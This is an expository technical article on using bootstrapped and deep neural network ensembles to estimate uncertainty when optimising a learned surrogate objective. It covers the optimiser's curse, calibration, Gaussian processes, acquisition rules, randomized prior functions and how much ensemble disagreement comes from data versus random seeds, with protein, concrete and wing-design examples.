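# Bootstrapped neural network ensembles as a guide to uncertainty when optimising a learned objective

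## Searching for the best input to a function learned from data

A learned objective is a function that someone fits to data and then maximises in place of the quantity they care about, the true objective. Researchers also call the fitted function a surrogate or a proxy. Engineers use one when a single evaluation of the true objective takes hours of simulation or weeks in a laboratory, and developers of language models use one when the true objective is a human judgement. A well-known hazard is that the function overestimates a disproportionate share of the inputs it scores highest. A search can therefore keep raising the learned score while the true value stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. One defence is an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained for the same task. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network, or member, learns from its own random resample of the data, and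 engineers treat disagreement between members as a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and an engineer who wants a brighter fluorescent protein can swap a few of them, but the only sure way to learn the brightness of a new sequence is to make it and measure it. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses two parent proteins that differ at thirteen positions. An earlier laboratory study had measured all $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ ways of mixing them, so any sequence chosen using the model can be checked against its true brightness. The learned objective is a linear model with a weight for every position and every pair of positions, 91 weights in all, fitted to as few as 96 of the measured sequences. In an ordinary project the brightness of the other 8,096 would be unknown, and if each of the thirteen positions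 could hold any of the twenty amino acids, there would be about $8 \times 10^{16}$ sequences to choose from.

The search can be very simple. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes one version, which starts from some sequence, scores every sequence that differs from it by one mutation, moves to the best of them, and repeats until the computing budget runs out or the prediction is high enough. When inputs are continuous and the model is a neural network $f_\phi$, a common search is gradient ascent, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x f_\phi(x_t)$, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the prediction. Neither procedure uses the true brightness. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), uses the term "objective hacking" for searches that exploit the model's inaccuracies in regions without training data.

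### The optimiser's curse

Suppose 100 candidate sequences are equally bright, and the estimate for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is the one with the largest error, which averages about 2.5. An engineer who picks that sequence gains nothing over picking any other, and should expect its brightness to fall about 2.5 short of the estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.85 for three to 2.5 for 100 and roughly 4.9 for a million.

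Real candidates are not all equally good, and the curse weakens as they separate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three alternatives whose true values lie an equal distance apart. At a spacing of one error standard deviation the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at a spacing of three it is 0.07. (Their original article had put the first of these at 0.22, so the curse fades more slowly than its first readers learned.)

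Suppose $n$ candidates have true values that are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors in their estimates are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest estimate then averages $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. On average, a share $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of any estimate is error. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$ and 100 candidates, the highest estimate averages about 3.5, while the true value of that candidate averages about 1.8. Multiplying every estimate by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ corrects for this, and is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend.

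This adjustment shrinks every estimate by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The engineer picked the right sequence but expected too much of it. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. For example, a pool might contain 50 sequences close to the measured ones, each with true value 1 and error standard deviation 0.5, and 50 remote sequences, each with true value 0 and error standard deviation 2. The highest estimate averages about 2.1 in the close group and about 4.5 in the remote group. A search for the highest estimate will therefore almost always return a remote sequence, with true value 0, even though half the pool has true value 1.

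Learned objectives tend to produce this second situation. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built *WingBench*, a benchmark in which optimisers and AI agents design aircraft wings using a fast learned model of aerodynamics and can check a few designs with slow fluid simulations. They note that the model's error variance is largest away from its training data, "which is where optimization pushes". In one run, the first wing had a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 20.6, but the simulator could not process its shape. The second, more conventional wing had a predicted ratio of 18.3 and a simulated ratio of 16.0. The third had a higher predicted ratio, 19.1, but a lower simulated one, 15.7.

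Similar sequences share much of their error under one fitted model. The formulas above assume independent errors, so they overstate the effect of scoring as many as 8,192 sequences.

### Uncertainty and calibration

To mark down the unreliable estimates, the engineer has to identify them, which requires separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome, such as the spread between two measurements of the same sequence, and no amount of further data removes it. When no measured sequence resembles the one under consideration, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more data would reduce it. If the noise is independent, the variance of a new measurement is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances. The epistemic part should guide the search, because only that part reflects how wrong the model may be about the sequence's average brightness. The total is easy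 to misread. In the fluorescence data, predictions of red brightness had wider intervals than predictions of blue as the search pushed for higher values, and Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest that the red measurements may simply have been noisier.

Calibration compares stated uncertainty with observed frequency. An 80% interval, for example, should contain the outcome 80% of the time (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021, *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*). The result depends on which estimates are counted. With the 100 equally bright sequences, each estimate plus or minus 1.96 is a valid 95% interval, and about 95 of the 100 contain the truth, but the interval around the highest estimate misses it 92% of the time. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect in simulated benchmark contests between equally good candidates. Going from one candidate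 to 50 cut the coverage of nominal 95% intervals around the winner from 95.7% to 49.3%, and every miss at 50 was an interval lying wholly above the truth. The intervals were, if anything, too wide, and they missed because their centres had shifted upward.

On one real data set, the gap was large even though the model was accurate. In *Releasing Low-Carbon Concrete Mixes on Model Predictions*, Upadhye (2026) fitted a model to 40 of 103 concrete mixes of known strength. The model was then used to select, from the other 63, the mix with the least embodied carbon among those with a predicted probability of at least 90% of being strong enough. Over 300 repetitions, the model's typical error was 0.9 megapascals, against a spread of 7.8 between mixes. Across all the mixes above the 90% threshold, the average predicted probability of being strong enough was 0.996 and the actual rate was 0.970, which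 most people would call good calibration. For the selected mix, those figures were 0.985 and 0.727. Unselected mixes with nearly the same predicted strength and uncertainty did much better, so the bad choices could not be identified from the model's own predictions.

Upadhye also proves that if the true function is a random draw from the model's prior (the distribution it assumes before seeing data), then the posterior (the distribution updated on the data) stays calibrated even at the selected input. This is because the posterior already takes account of the data that drove the selection. But nobody designing proteins or concrete can know that the prior is right in this sense, and Fannjiang and Listgarten stress that Bayesian uncertainty has no general guarantee of calibration.

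Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's errors on data with known outcomes, and guarantees their coverage without assuming the model is correct. Fannjiang and colleagues extended this guarantee to cases where the model itself chose the new input. In their fluorescence experiments, they drew designed protein sequences with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is predicted brightness, so a larger $\lambda$ means a more aggressive search. Their 90% intervals met the coverage target, with coverage of at most 92.4%. At $\lambda = 6$ with 96 or 192 training sequences, though, many intervals spanned every brightness in the data set, making them valid but of little use. The guarantee also holds only on average over repeated data sets and designs, not for a particular protein.

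The evidence is mixed on whether better calibration improves search. Deshpande and Kuleshov enforced calibration during the search and reached the optimum in fewer steps. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) found that, within a given family of models, runs with lower calibration error generally did no better, and that recalibration slightly worsened the results of several models. A partial explanation is that search depends heavily on which inputs are more uncertain than others, and stretching all the intervals by a common factor can correct the coverage of the 80% intervals without changing that order.

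### Gaussian processes

The standard model with epistemic uncertainty built in is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its main ingredient is the kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula for how strongly the function values at two inputs are expected to be related. A common kernel is $\alpha_0 \exp(-\sum_i \alpha_i (x_i - x_i')^2)$, under which neighbours have similar values and distant inputs are nearly independent. For proteins, the distance might count the positions at which two sequences differ. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the result of conditioning on $n$ noise-free measurements $y$. With a prior mean of zero, the value at a new input $x$ is normal with mean and variance

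$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x .$$

Here $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between measured inputs, and $k_x$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each measured input. Measurement noise of variance $s^2$ adds $s^2$ to each diagonal entry of $K$.

The formulas are easiest to read with one measurement. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the measured value is 2, and the correlation between the measured input and the new one is $\rho$. The mean is $2\rho$ and the variance is $1-\rho^2$. A closely related sequence with $\rho = 0.9$ gets a prediction of 1.8 with standard deviation 0.44, and a remote sequence with $\rho = 0.1$ gets 0.2 with standard deviation almost 1. The mean falls back to the prior mean far from the data, so the model shrinks its least certain estimates the most, as the unequal-noise example required. The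 variance depends on where the measurements lie, not on their values. A surprising result therefore does not widen any intervals unless the engineer also re-estimates the kernel's parameters, and a badly chosen kernel can produce wrong predictions with narrow intervals.

People turn to neural networks for two reasons. First, exact computation with $K$ takes time proportional to $n^3$, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Fannjiang and colleagues used a neural network in a second experiment, where they had measurements of about 8.5 million variants of a viral shell protein and $K$ would have held some $7 \times 10^{13}$ numbers. Second, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, point out that standard kernels rely on plain Euclidean distance, which is often a poor guide to similarity when inputs have many dimensions,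 whereas a network can learn its own measure of similarity from the data.

### With and without new measurements

How the engineer should use $\sigma(x)$ depends on whether more measurements will follow. In closed-loop search, the engineer measures the chosen sequence, refits the model and chooses again. This is called Bayesian optimisation when the model is Bayesian. In offline search, the model is frozen and no new measurements arrive, so the search result is final. According to Kim and colleagues, closed-loop methods seek out uncertain inputs to learn about them, while offline methods tend to avoid them.

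In a closed loop, the searcher measures the sequences that the model rates highly, so one laboratory experiment reveals an overestimate, and refitting the model corrects it. An underestimate gets no such correction, because nobody measures a sequence that looks bad. Upadhye makes this point about searches under constraints, where a region that the model wrongly rules out may never receive a trial. So a closed-loop searcher has good reason to lean towards optimism. With a frozen model, the engineer commits to a sequence before any measurement can reveal that the model overestimated it.

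WingBench gives an idea of how much feedback from simulations can matter. One evolutionary search spent all 4,096 queries on the learned model and then simulated its 32 top-scoring wings. A second version spread the same number of queries between simulations and used each result, along with 62 earlier ones, to redirect the search. At the lowest of three lift targets, none of the first version's ten runs ended with a wing that the simulator could score, compared with six of the second version's ten. At the other two targets, the first version succeeded in four and five runs, and the second succeeded in all ten at both. Successful wings from the two versions were about equally good, so most of the benefit came from avoiding designs that failed outright.

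The settings overlap in practice. Fannjiang and Listgarten observe that protein engineers want as few rounds as possible, ideally one, and no later measurement can correct the choice made in the last round of any closed loop.

### Rules for choosing the next input

An acquisition rule uses $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to choose what to measure next. Suppose the brightest sequence so far has a measured brightness of 1.0, and two candidates remain. Sequence A is similar to sequences already measured, with $\mu = 1.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Sequence B is unlike anything in the data, with $\mu = 1.0$ and $\sigma = 0.6$.

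Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best measured value $f^*$, counting a failure to beat it as zero. It equals $\Delta\,\Phi(\Delta/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Delta = \mu(x) - f^*$ and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The upper confidence bound is $\mu + \beta\sigma$, where the user sets the weight $\beta$. Thompson sampling draws one function at random from the posterior and measures wherever that function is highest. An ensemble can imitate this by picking one member at random and maximising its prediction. The pessimistic score, used in the frozen setting, is $\mu - \beta\sigma$. With an ensemble, it can instead be the lowest prediction among the members.

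| Rule | Sequence A | Sequence B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |
| Expected improvement | 0.20 | 0.24 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, $\beta = 1$ | 1.3 | 1.6 | B |
| Thompson sampling, independent draws | highest in 63% of draws | highest in 37% | A or B |
| Pessimistic score, $\beta = 1$ | 1.1 | 0.4 | A |

B is expected to be no brighter than the current best, but two of the closed-loop rules choose it because it might turn out to be much brighter. The upper confidence bound is higher for B than for A at any $\beta$ above 0.4. If B's mean is raised to 1.3, maximising the mean alone switches the choice to B, while the pessimistic score is still higher for A at any $\beta$ above 0.2.

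The lowest-member version behaves similarly, with a penalty that depends on the size of the ensemble. Five members might score A at 1.07, 1.14, 1.20, 1.26 and 1.33, and the original B at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8, which gives the means and standard deviations above. The lowest scores are 1.07 for A and 0.2 for B, so the rule selects A. If the predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.5. Adding members therefore also makes the rule more cautious.

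Even with a frozen model, pessimism may not be the right response. Frazier notes that a designer who cares only about the average outcome, and has finished sampling, should take the input with the highest posterior mean. If the posterior is correct, that mean already includes the shrinkage that removes the optimiser's curse, and preferring A to the improved B gives up 0.1 of expected brightness. One argument for the penalty is risk aversion, since an engineer with a single attempt may prefer a modest success to a gamble. The other is that $\mu$ may be too high. Far from the data, a Gaussian process falls back to its prior mean, but an ordinary neural network need not, so its overestimates there can go uncorrected. This second argument works only if $\sigma$ is large where $\mu$ is too high. An ordinary network trained to predict brightness returns only $\mu$, so an ensemble uses the disagreement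 between its members as a substitute for $\sigma$.

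## How ensemble members are made to differ

Members of an ensemble can disagree only if something about their training differs. An engineer can give each member different data, start each from different random weights, or add a different random function to each. With any of these methods, the members can still agree at inputs where uncertainty should be high, and those inputs vary with the method.

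Suppose the measurements are $(1,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,2)$, and each ensemble member is a line through the origin, $\hat y = \theta x$. The least-squares slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 13/14$, or about 0.93. The loss has a single minimum, so training ends at this slope from any starting value. Members that differ only in their random seeds therefore make the same prediction at every $x$.

### Resampling and reweighting

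To bootstrap, the engineer trains each member on its own draw of $n$ points, taken with replacement from the original $n$. The draw $(1,1), (1,1), (2,3)$ gives a slope of 1.33, while $(2,3), (3,2), (3,2)$ gives 0.82 and $(1,1), (3,2), (3,2)$ gives 0.68. Across all 27 equally likely draws, the slope has a standard deviation of 0.27, so predictions at $x$ have a standard deviation of $0.27x$ and the members disagree more as they extrapolate further. The rationale is that the sample resembles the population it came from, so the variation between resamples should resemble the variation between fresh data sets.

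Each resample leaves some points out. A given point out of $n$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which is 0.70 for three points and approaches $1-1/e \approx 0.63$ as $n$ grows. A resample of the 96 protein sequences in the fluorescence example's smallest training set would contain about 61 distinct sequences, fewer than the model's 91 weights.

Random reweighting avoids these omissions. Each member minimises a weighted loss,

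$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

with its own random weights $w_i$. Resampling is the special case in which $w_i$ counts how often point $i$ came up, so about 37% of the weights are zero. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, instead use weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which an engineer can produce by drawing $n$ exponential random numbers and dividing each by their average. Every weight is positive, so every member sees all the data, and the large-sample theory is the same as for resampling. In the line example, weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 give a slope of 1.05.

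Another scheme, double-or-nothing, gives each point a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. It suits data that arrive one at a time, because each point's weight is independent of the others. All these weights have mean 1 and variance close to 1, and in large samples the spread of the fitted models depends mainly on that variance. A milder version keeps each point with probability $p$ and gives the kept points weight $1/p$. At $p = 0.9$ the variance of the weights is 0.11, so the members spread about a third as widely as under the full bootstrap.

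### Deep ensembles

Most ensembles of neural networks do not use resampling at all. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the usual recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The engineer trains $M$ networks on the full data set, five by default, with different initial weights and a different random order of the data. Each network has two outputs, a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and training minimises

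$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)}.$$

The second term penalises a network for stating little noise when its error is large, and the first penalises it for stating a lot of noise everywhere. (The recipe also has an optional step that trains on slightly altered inputs.) The ensemble's combined mean and variance are

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2 .$$

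The first part of the variance is the members' average estimate of the aleatoric noise, and the second part is their disagreement. In the earlier example, five members scored sequence B at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8. If each also estimated the noise variance as 0.04, the combined variance would be $0.04 + 0.29 = 0.33$. A search should use only the disagreement, 0.29. With so few members this estimate is somewhat low, since dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ gives 0.37.

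Random seeds matter for neural networks because the loss has many minima, and because the data leave some weights undetermined. To see the second effect, suppose a linear model for proteins has one weight per mutation, and no measured sequence contains a certain mutation. The gradient for that weight is always zero, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, and the members give different predictions for every sequence with that mutation. How much they differ depends on the scale of the starting weights, which engineers usually choose to make training run smoothly. If the loss penalises large weights, the unused weight shrinks to zero in every member, and this difference disappears.

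Changing the random seed and changing the training data produce different kinds of variation between ensemble members. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, note that training randomness remains even with infinite data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, argue that a deep ensemble captures only this randomness, because all its members see the same sample, and that calibrated uncertainty needs both kinds of variation. For regression, they propose a modified parametric bootstrap, which varies the data by simulating new outcomes instead of leaving points out. They found that it improved on standard deep ensembles.

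### Bootstrapped heads on a shared network

Training $M$ separate networks takes $M$ times as much computation as training one. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) reduces this computation in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. DQN is a network that predicts the total future reward from each available action. The bootstrapped version has one shared body that processes the input and ten separate output branches, or heads, each with its own predictions. A random mask determines which heads may learn from which experience. At the start of each game, the agent picks a head at random and follows that head's preferred actions until the game ends, which imitates Thompson sampling. The ten-headed network took less than 20% longer to train than the ordinary one. However, its heads are less diverse than separate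 networks because they all depend on the same learned features.

Osband and colleagues, whose method made "bootstrapped" networks popular in reinforcement learning, found bootstrapped data essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates in a small regression problem with twenty noisy points and a gap in the inputs. In their main experiments, on Atari video games, the agent performed about equally well whatever share of the experience the masks gave each head, so they gave every head all of it and did no bootstrapping.

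One of their explanations is that each head learns partly from its own earlier predictions, so small initial differences can grow. Another is that Atari games are deterministic, so repeated experience contains no noise to resample. Neither explanation applies to an engineer fitting a fixed set of noisy measurements, which is closer to the regression problem.

### Prior functions

If the three measurements were instead $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, every resample would give a slope of exactly 1, and so would every reweighting. Bootstrapping would give zero uncertainty at every input, even at $x = 1{,}000$, although three points could easily fall on a line by chance.

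Resampling only the observed data can trap a closed-loop search on a poor option. In *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, Osband and Van Roy (2015) describe a choice between an option that always gives a reward of 0.01 and one that gives 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, so the second is worth twice as much on average. After one trial of each, there is a 98% chance that the better option has given nothing. The worse option then looks better in every resample, so the search keeps choosing it and learns nothing more about the other. Osband and Van Roy fix this by adding one artificial observation per option before resampling, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, they show that suitable artificial data and exponential weights reproduce exact Bayesian sampling.

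With many input dimensions, it is hard to know where to put artificial data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a random function to each member instead. For member $k$, the engineer

1. resamples the data or adds noise to the outcomes,
2. draws a random function $p_k$, typically a second network with random weights, and freezes it,
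3. trains a network $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the altered data,
4. uses $f_k + p_k$ as the member's prediction.

Near the data, $f_k$ learns to correct the errors in $p_k$. The loss does not require this elsewhere, so the members' predictions still differ there because their prior functions differ. In the protein example, each member would retain its own random effect for the unmeasured mutation, even with a penalty on the trained weights. The engineer can also set the scale of $p_k$ directly, without changing the initial weights that training depends on.

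For linear models with normal noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this recipe is exact. Let the noise variance be $\sigma^2$ and let the prior for the slope be normal with mean zero and variance $\lambda$. Each member draws a prior slope $a$ from that distribution, adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome to get $\tilde y_i$, and then minimises

$$\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - (a+\theta)x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\theta^2 .$$

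The resulting slope, $a+\theta$, is a draw from the Bayesian posterior. With $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$ and the three points on a line, a member with no added noise ends with a slope of $(14+a)/15$, which is 0.87 for a prior slope of $a = -1$ and 1.00 for $a = 1$. The table gives the standard deviation of the members' slopes under each recipe. All recipes with a prior function use the same penalty.

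| Recipe | $(1,1), (2,3), (3,2)$ | $(1,1), (2,2), (3,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 0.27 | 0 |
| Prior function | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Resampling and prior function | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Added noise and prior function (exact posterior) | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Resampling does well in the first column because it estimates the noise from the scatter of the points. The points in the second column have no scatter, so only a recipe that is given the noise level gets the right answer. The prior function alone produces too little disagreement in both columns, since three points are enough for the trained slope to cancel most of the prior function.

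This exactness does not hold for neural networks, where the evidence comes from experiments. Osband and colleagues used a grid of $N$ rows in which an agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the agent receives the reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step, so an agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts. They tested ensembles of 20 members on grids of up to 60 rows. Bootstrapping without a prior function failed on large grids, and so did pulling each member's weights towards its own random starting point. With additive prior functions, learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. In a second task, where the agent had to swing a pole upright and balance it, only the ensemble with prior functions earned positive reward.

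These tasks favour the method because they give no reward until the agent has explored. An ensemble trained only on zeros may learn to predict zero everywhere, and prior functions prevent this. Protein data sets, however, usually contain some variation in brightness from the start. It is also unclear which prior function to use, since its scale strongly affected the results and a random network may not vary in the ways that real proteins do.

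Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, returns to artificial data, drawing observations from a distribution that the user specifies and training on a random weighting of real and artificial points. The artificial points receive an average share $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ of the weight, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior and $n$ is the number of measurements. With $\alpha = 5$ and $n = 96$, this is about 5%. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the method reduces to bootstrapping with Dirichlet weights. In reinforcement learning it needs only one network, because the agent follows a single sampled function at a time, and it solved grid problems of up to 50 rows. Computing disagreement at a given input would still require training several networks.

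### Does bootstrapping help neural networks?

If random seeds and prior functions already make networks differ, bootstrapping may only deprive them of data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that it made their ensembles worse, and suggested this was because each network saw only about 63% of the distinct training points. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested that explanation in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* and found that bootstrapped ensembles had no advantage over simpler ones even after adjusting for the share of distinct points. Lost data therefore cannot fully explain the bootstrap's poor results, so there is less reason to expect that Dirichlet weights would fix them by keeping every point.

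*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports another negative result, again on Atari games. Masking some of the experience from each member, with the masking parameter at 0.75, lowered performance in the games tested. The researchers could not isolate the cause, because masking gives each member less experience and effectively smaller training batches, and also makes the members more diverse, which their main experiments had found to be harmful in itself. In an ensemble of ten, each member generates only a tenth of the shared experience and learns poorly from the rest. In most of 55 games, individual members did worse than an agent trained alone, although a majority vote among them often made up the loss. An engineer with a fixed set of measurements would not have members learning poorly from each other's experience, because no member generates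 the data, but masking would still leave each member with fewer training examples.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) make the case for bootstrapping in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. They start from Bayesian linear regression, in which the noise may be larger at some inputs than at others. With random seeds alone, all members are identical, as in the line example. With prior functions and added noise of the right size at each input, a large ensemble matches the posterior exactly. The interesting case is an ensemble with prior functions and no bootstrapping. If its average prediction is correct, they prove that its divergence from the true posterior is on average at least

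$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln \frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i},$$

where $T$ is the number of measurements, $\gamma_i$ is the signal-to-noise ratio along the $i$th of $d$ perpendicular directions in the input space, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average of these ratios. (The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.) The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal and grows as they become more uneven.

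The reason is that an ensemble whose members differ only in their prior functions has variances proportional to the squares of the correct ones. In the table above, for example, the slope had a variance of $(1/15)^2$ instead of $1/15$. With a single slope, the engineer can correct this by making the prior function about 3.9 times larger. With two directions, one scale may not suit both. Suppose there are 100 measurements, and the signal-to-noise ratios in the two directions are 1.9 and 0.1. The correct variances then differ by a factor of 17, and the ensemble's by a factor of 300. At the scale that minimises the divergence, the standard deviation is still 27% too small in the well-measured direction and three times too large in the other. More data does not help, since the bound rises from 0.79 at 100 measurements towards 0.83.

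This argument is limited because its exact result requires the engineer to know how noisy each measurement is, and because its "bootstrapping" adds noise rather than resampling the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks on classification, where bootstrapping meant giving the training examples double-or-nothing or similar weights.

They scored both marginal predictions, which concern one outcome at a time, and joint predictions, which concern several outcomes together. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 2 for the other. A marginal score therefore cannot distinguish the aleatoric uncertainty about the fair coin from the epistemic uncertainty about the other.

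On synthetic problems with 100 input dimensions, no ensemble was distinguishable from a single network on marginal predictions, but prior functions greatly improved joint predictions. Adding bootstrapping gave no further improvement when the experimenters tuned the settings separately for each problem, but it did help when they used the same settings for all problems. It also helped when they made the noise uneven by flipping a quarter of the labels in one class.

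The results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, were similar. With clean labels and ten members, bootstrapping gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and dropping half the data for each member made even the marginal predictions worse. The experimenters then mislabelled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes. With these labels, prior functions helped little, but joint predictions improved when each member kept 75% or 90% of the data. In a small decision problem with four options and uneven noise, Thompson sampling lost the least reward when the ensemble used both bootstrapping and prior functions, and the most when it used neither.

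Dwaracherla and colleagues object that the study by Nixon and colleagues covered only small ensembles, problems with little noise, and marginal predictions. The objection about marginal predictions is strong, because a search needs the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The other two do little to weaken Nixon and colleagues' practical advice, because small ensembles and clean data are common, and bootstrapping didn't improve joint predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images either. The positive results for bootstrapping come mostly from problems with deliberately uneven noise. An engineer whose measurements are much noisier for some sequences than for others therefore has a reason to try mild reweighting. When noise is low and uniform, prior functions look like the better choice.

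### How much disagreement comes from the data

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much each source of variation contributes by training networks on several reweighted versions of the same data set, with several random seeds for each version. For example, if two networks with different seeds predict 1.0 and 1.4 on one version, and two more predict 1.1 and 1.7 on another, the version averages are 1.2 and 1.4, with a variance of 0.01. The variance between seeds within a version averages 0.065. The total variance of the four predictions is the sum of these, 0.075, so the seeds account for most of it in this example.

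Jain and Bates studied classification, where a prediction is a list of class probabilities $\hat p$, and they used entropy $H$ in place of variance. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is $H(\mathbb{E}[\hat p]) - \mathbb{E}[H(\hat p)]$, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. It splits into two parts in the same way:

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}[\hat p]) - \mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p])\big]}_{\text{resampling}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p]) - \mathbb{E}_s[H(\hat p)]\big]}_{\text{seeds}},$$

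where $D$ is the reweighted data set and $s$ is the seed. They used Dirichlet weights, so every network saw all the data.

| Data set | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
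| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The seed part was larger on all four data sets. The uncertainty estimate from an ordinary deep ensemble was close to the seed part in size and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. By these ratios, a deep ensemble's estimate would be roughly 55% to 80% of the total from a bootstrapped ensemble.

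The data may contribute even less. An average over a few seeds retains some seed variation, which is included in simple estimates of the effect of resampling. In the variance version, this raises the ratio by about one divided by the number of seeds. The increase would be about 0.25 for ImageNet, where Jain and Bates used four seeds, and 0.1 for the others, where they used ten.

Learned objectives for design usually predict a number rather than a class. Jain and Bates cite work on regression by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, who also found that training randomness often outweighs variation in the data. The smallest of the four data sets had 900 examples and the highest ratio. Variation in the data might therefore matter more with 96 protein sequences, but four data sets are too few to establish a trend.

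It is harder to tell whether the total disagreement is the right size. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian one as the data grow, but they assume that the model is correct, that the data determine its parameters uniquely, and that training finds the maximum-likelihood fit. Under these assumptions the seed contributes nothing to the disagreement, as with the line through the origin. In their experiments the seed contributed most of the disagreement, so the theorem does not cover most of what they measured.

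## What disagreement measures, and what a single network offers instead

Using an ensemble's disagreement in place of a Gaussian process's $\sigma(x)$ assumes that the two behave alike. On one account they do, because the ensemble's members resemble samples from a Bayesian posterior. On a rival account, disagreement mostly reflects the networks' limited size, and shows how much a prediction would change if the engineer trained a larger network. If the rival account is right, members can agree closely about an input that the data provide little information about.

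### Members as samples from a posterior

A Bayesian prediction is an average over every setting $w$ of the network's weights, in proportion to the posterior probability of each setting given the data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that a deep ensemble approximates it well. Training with a penalty on large weights amounts to finding a peak of the posterior under a normal prior, and different random seeds lead to different peaks. Weights near one peak tend to give almost the same function, so adding a new peak improves the average more than adding more points near the same peak.

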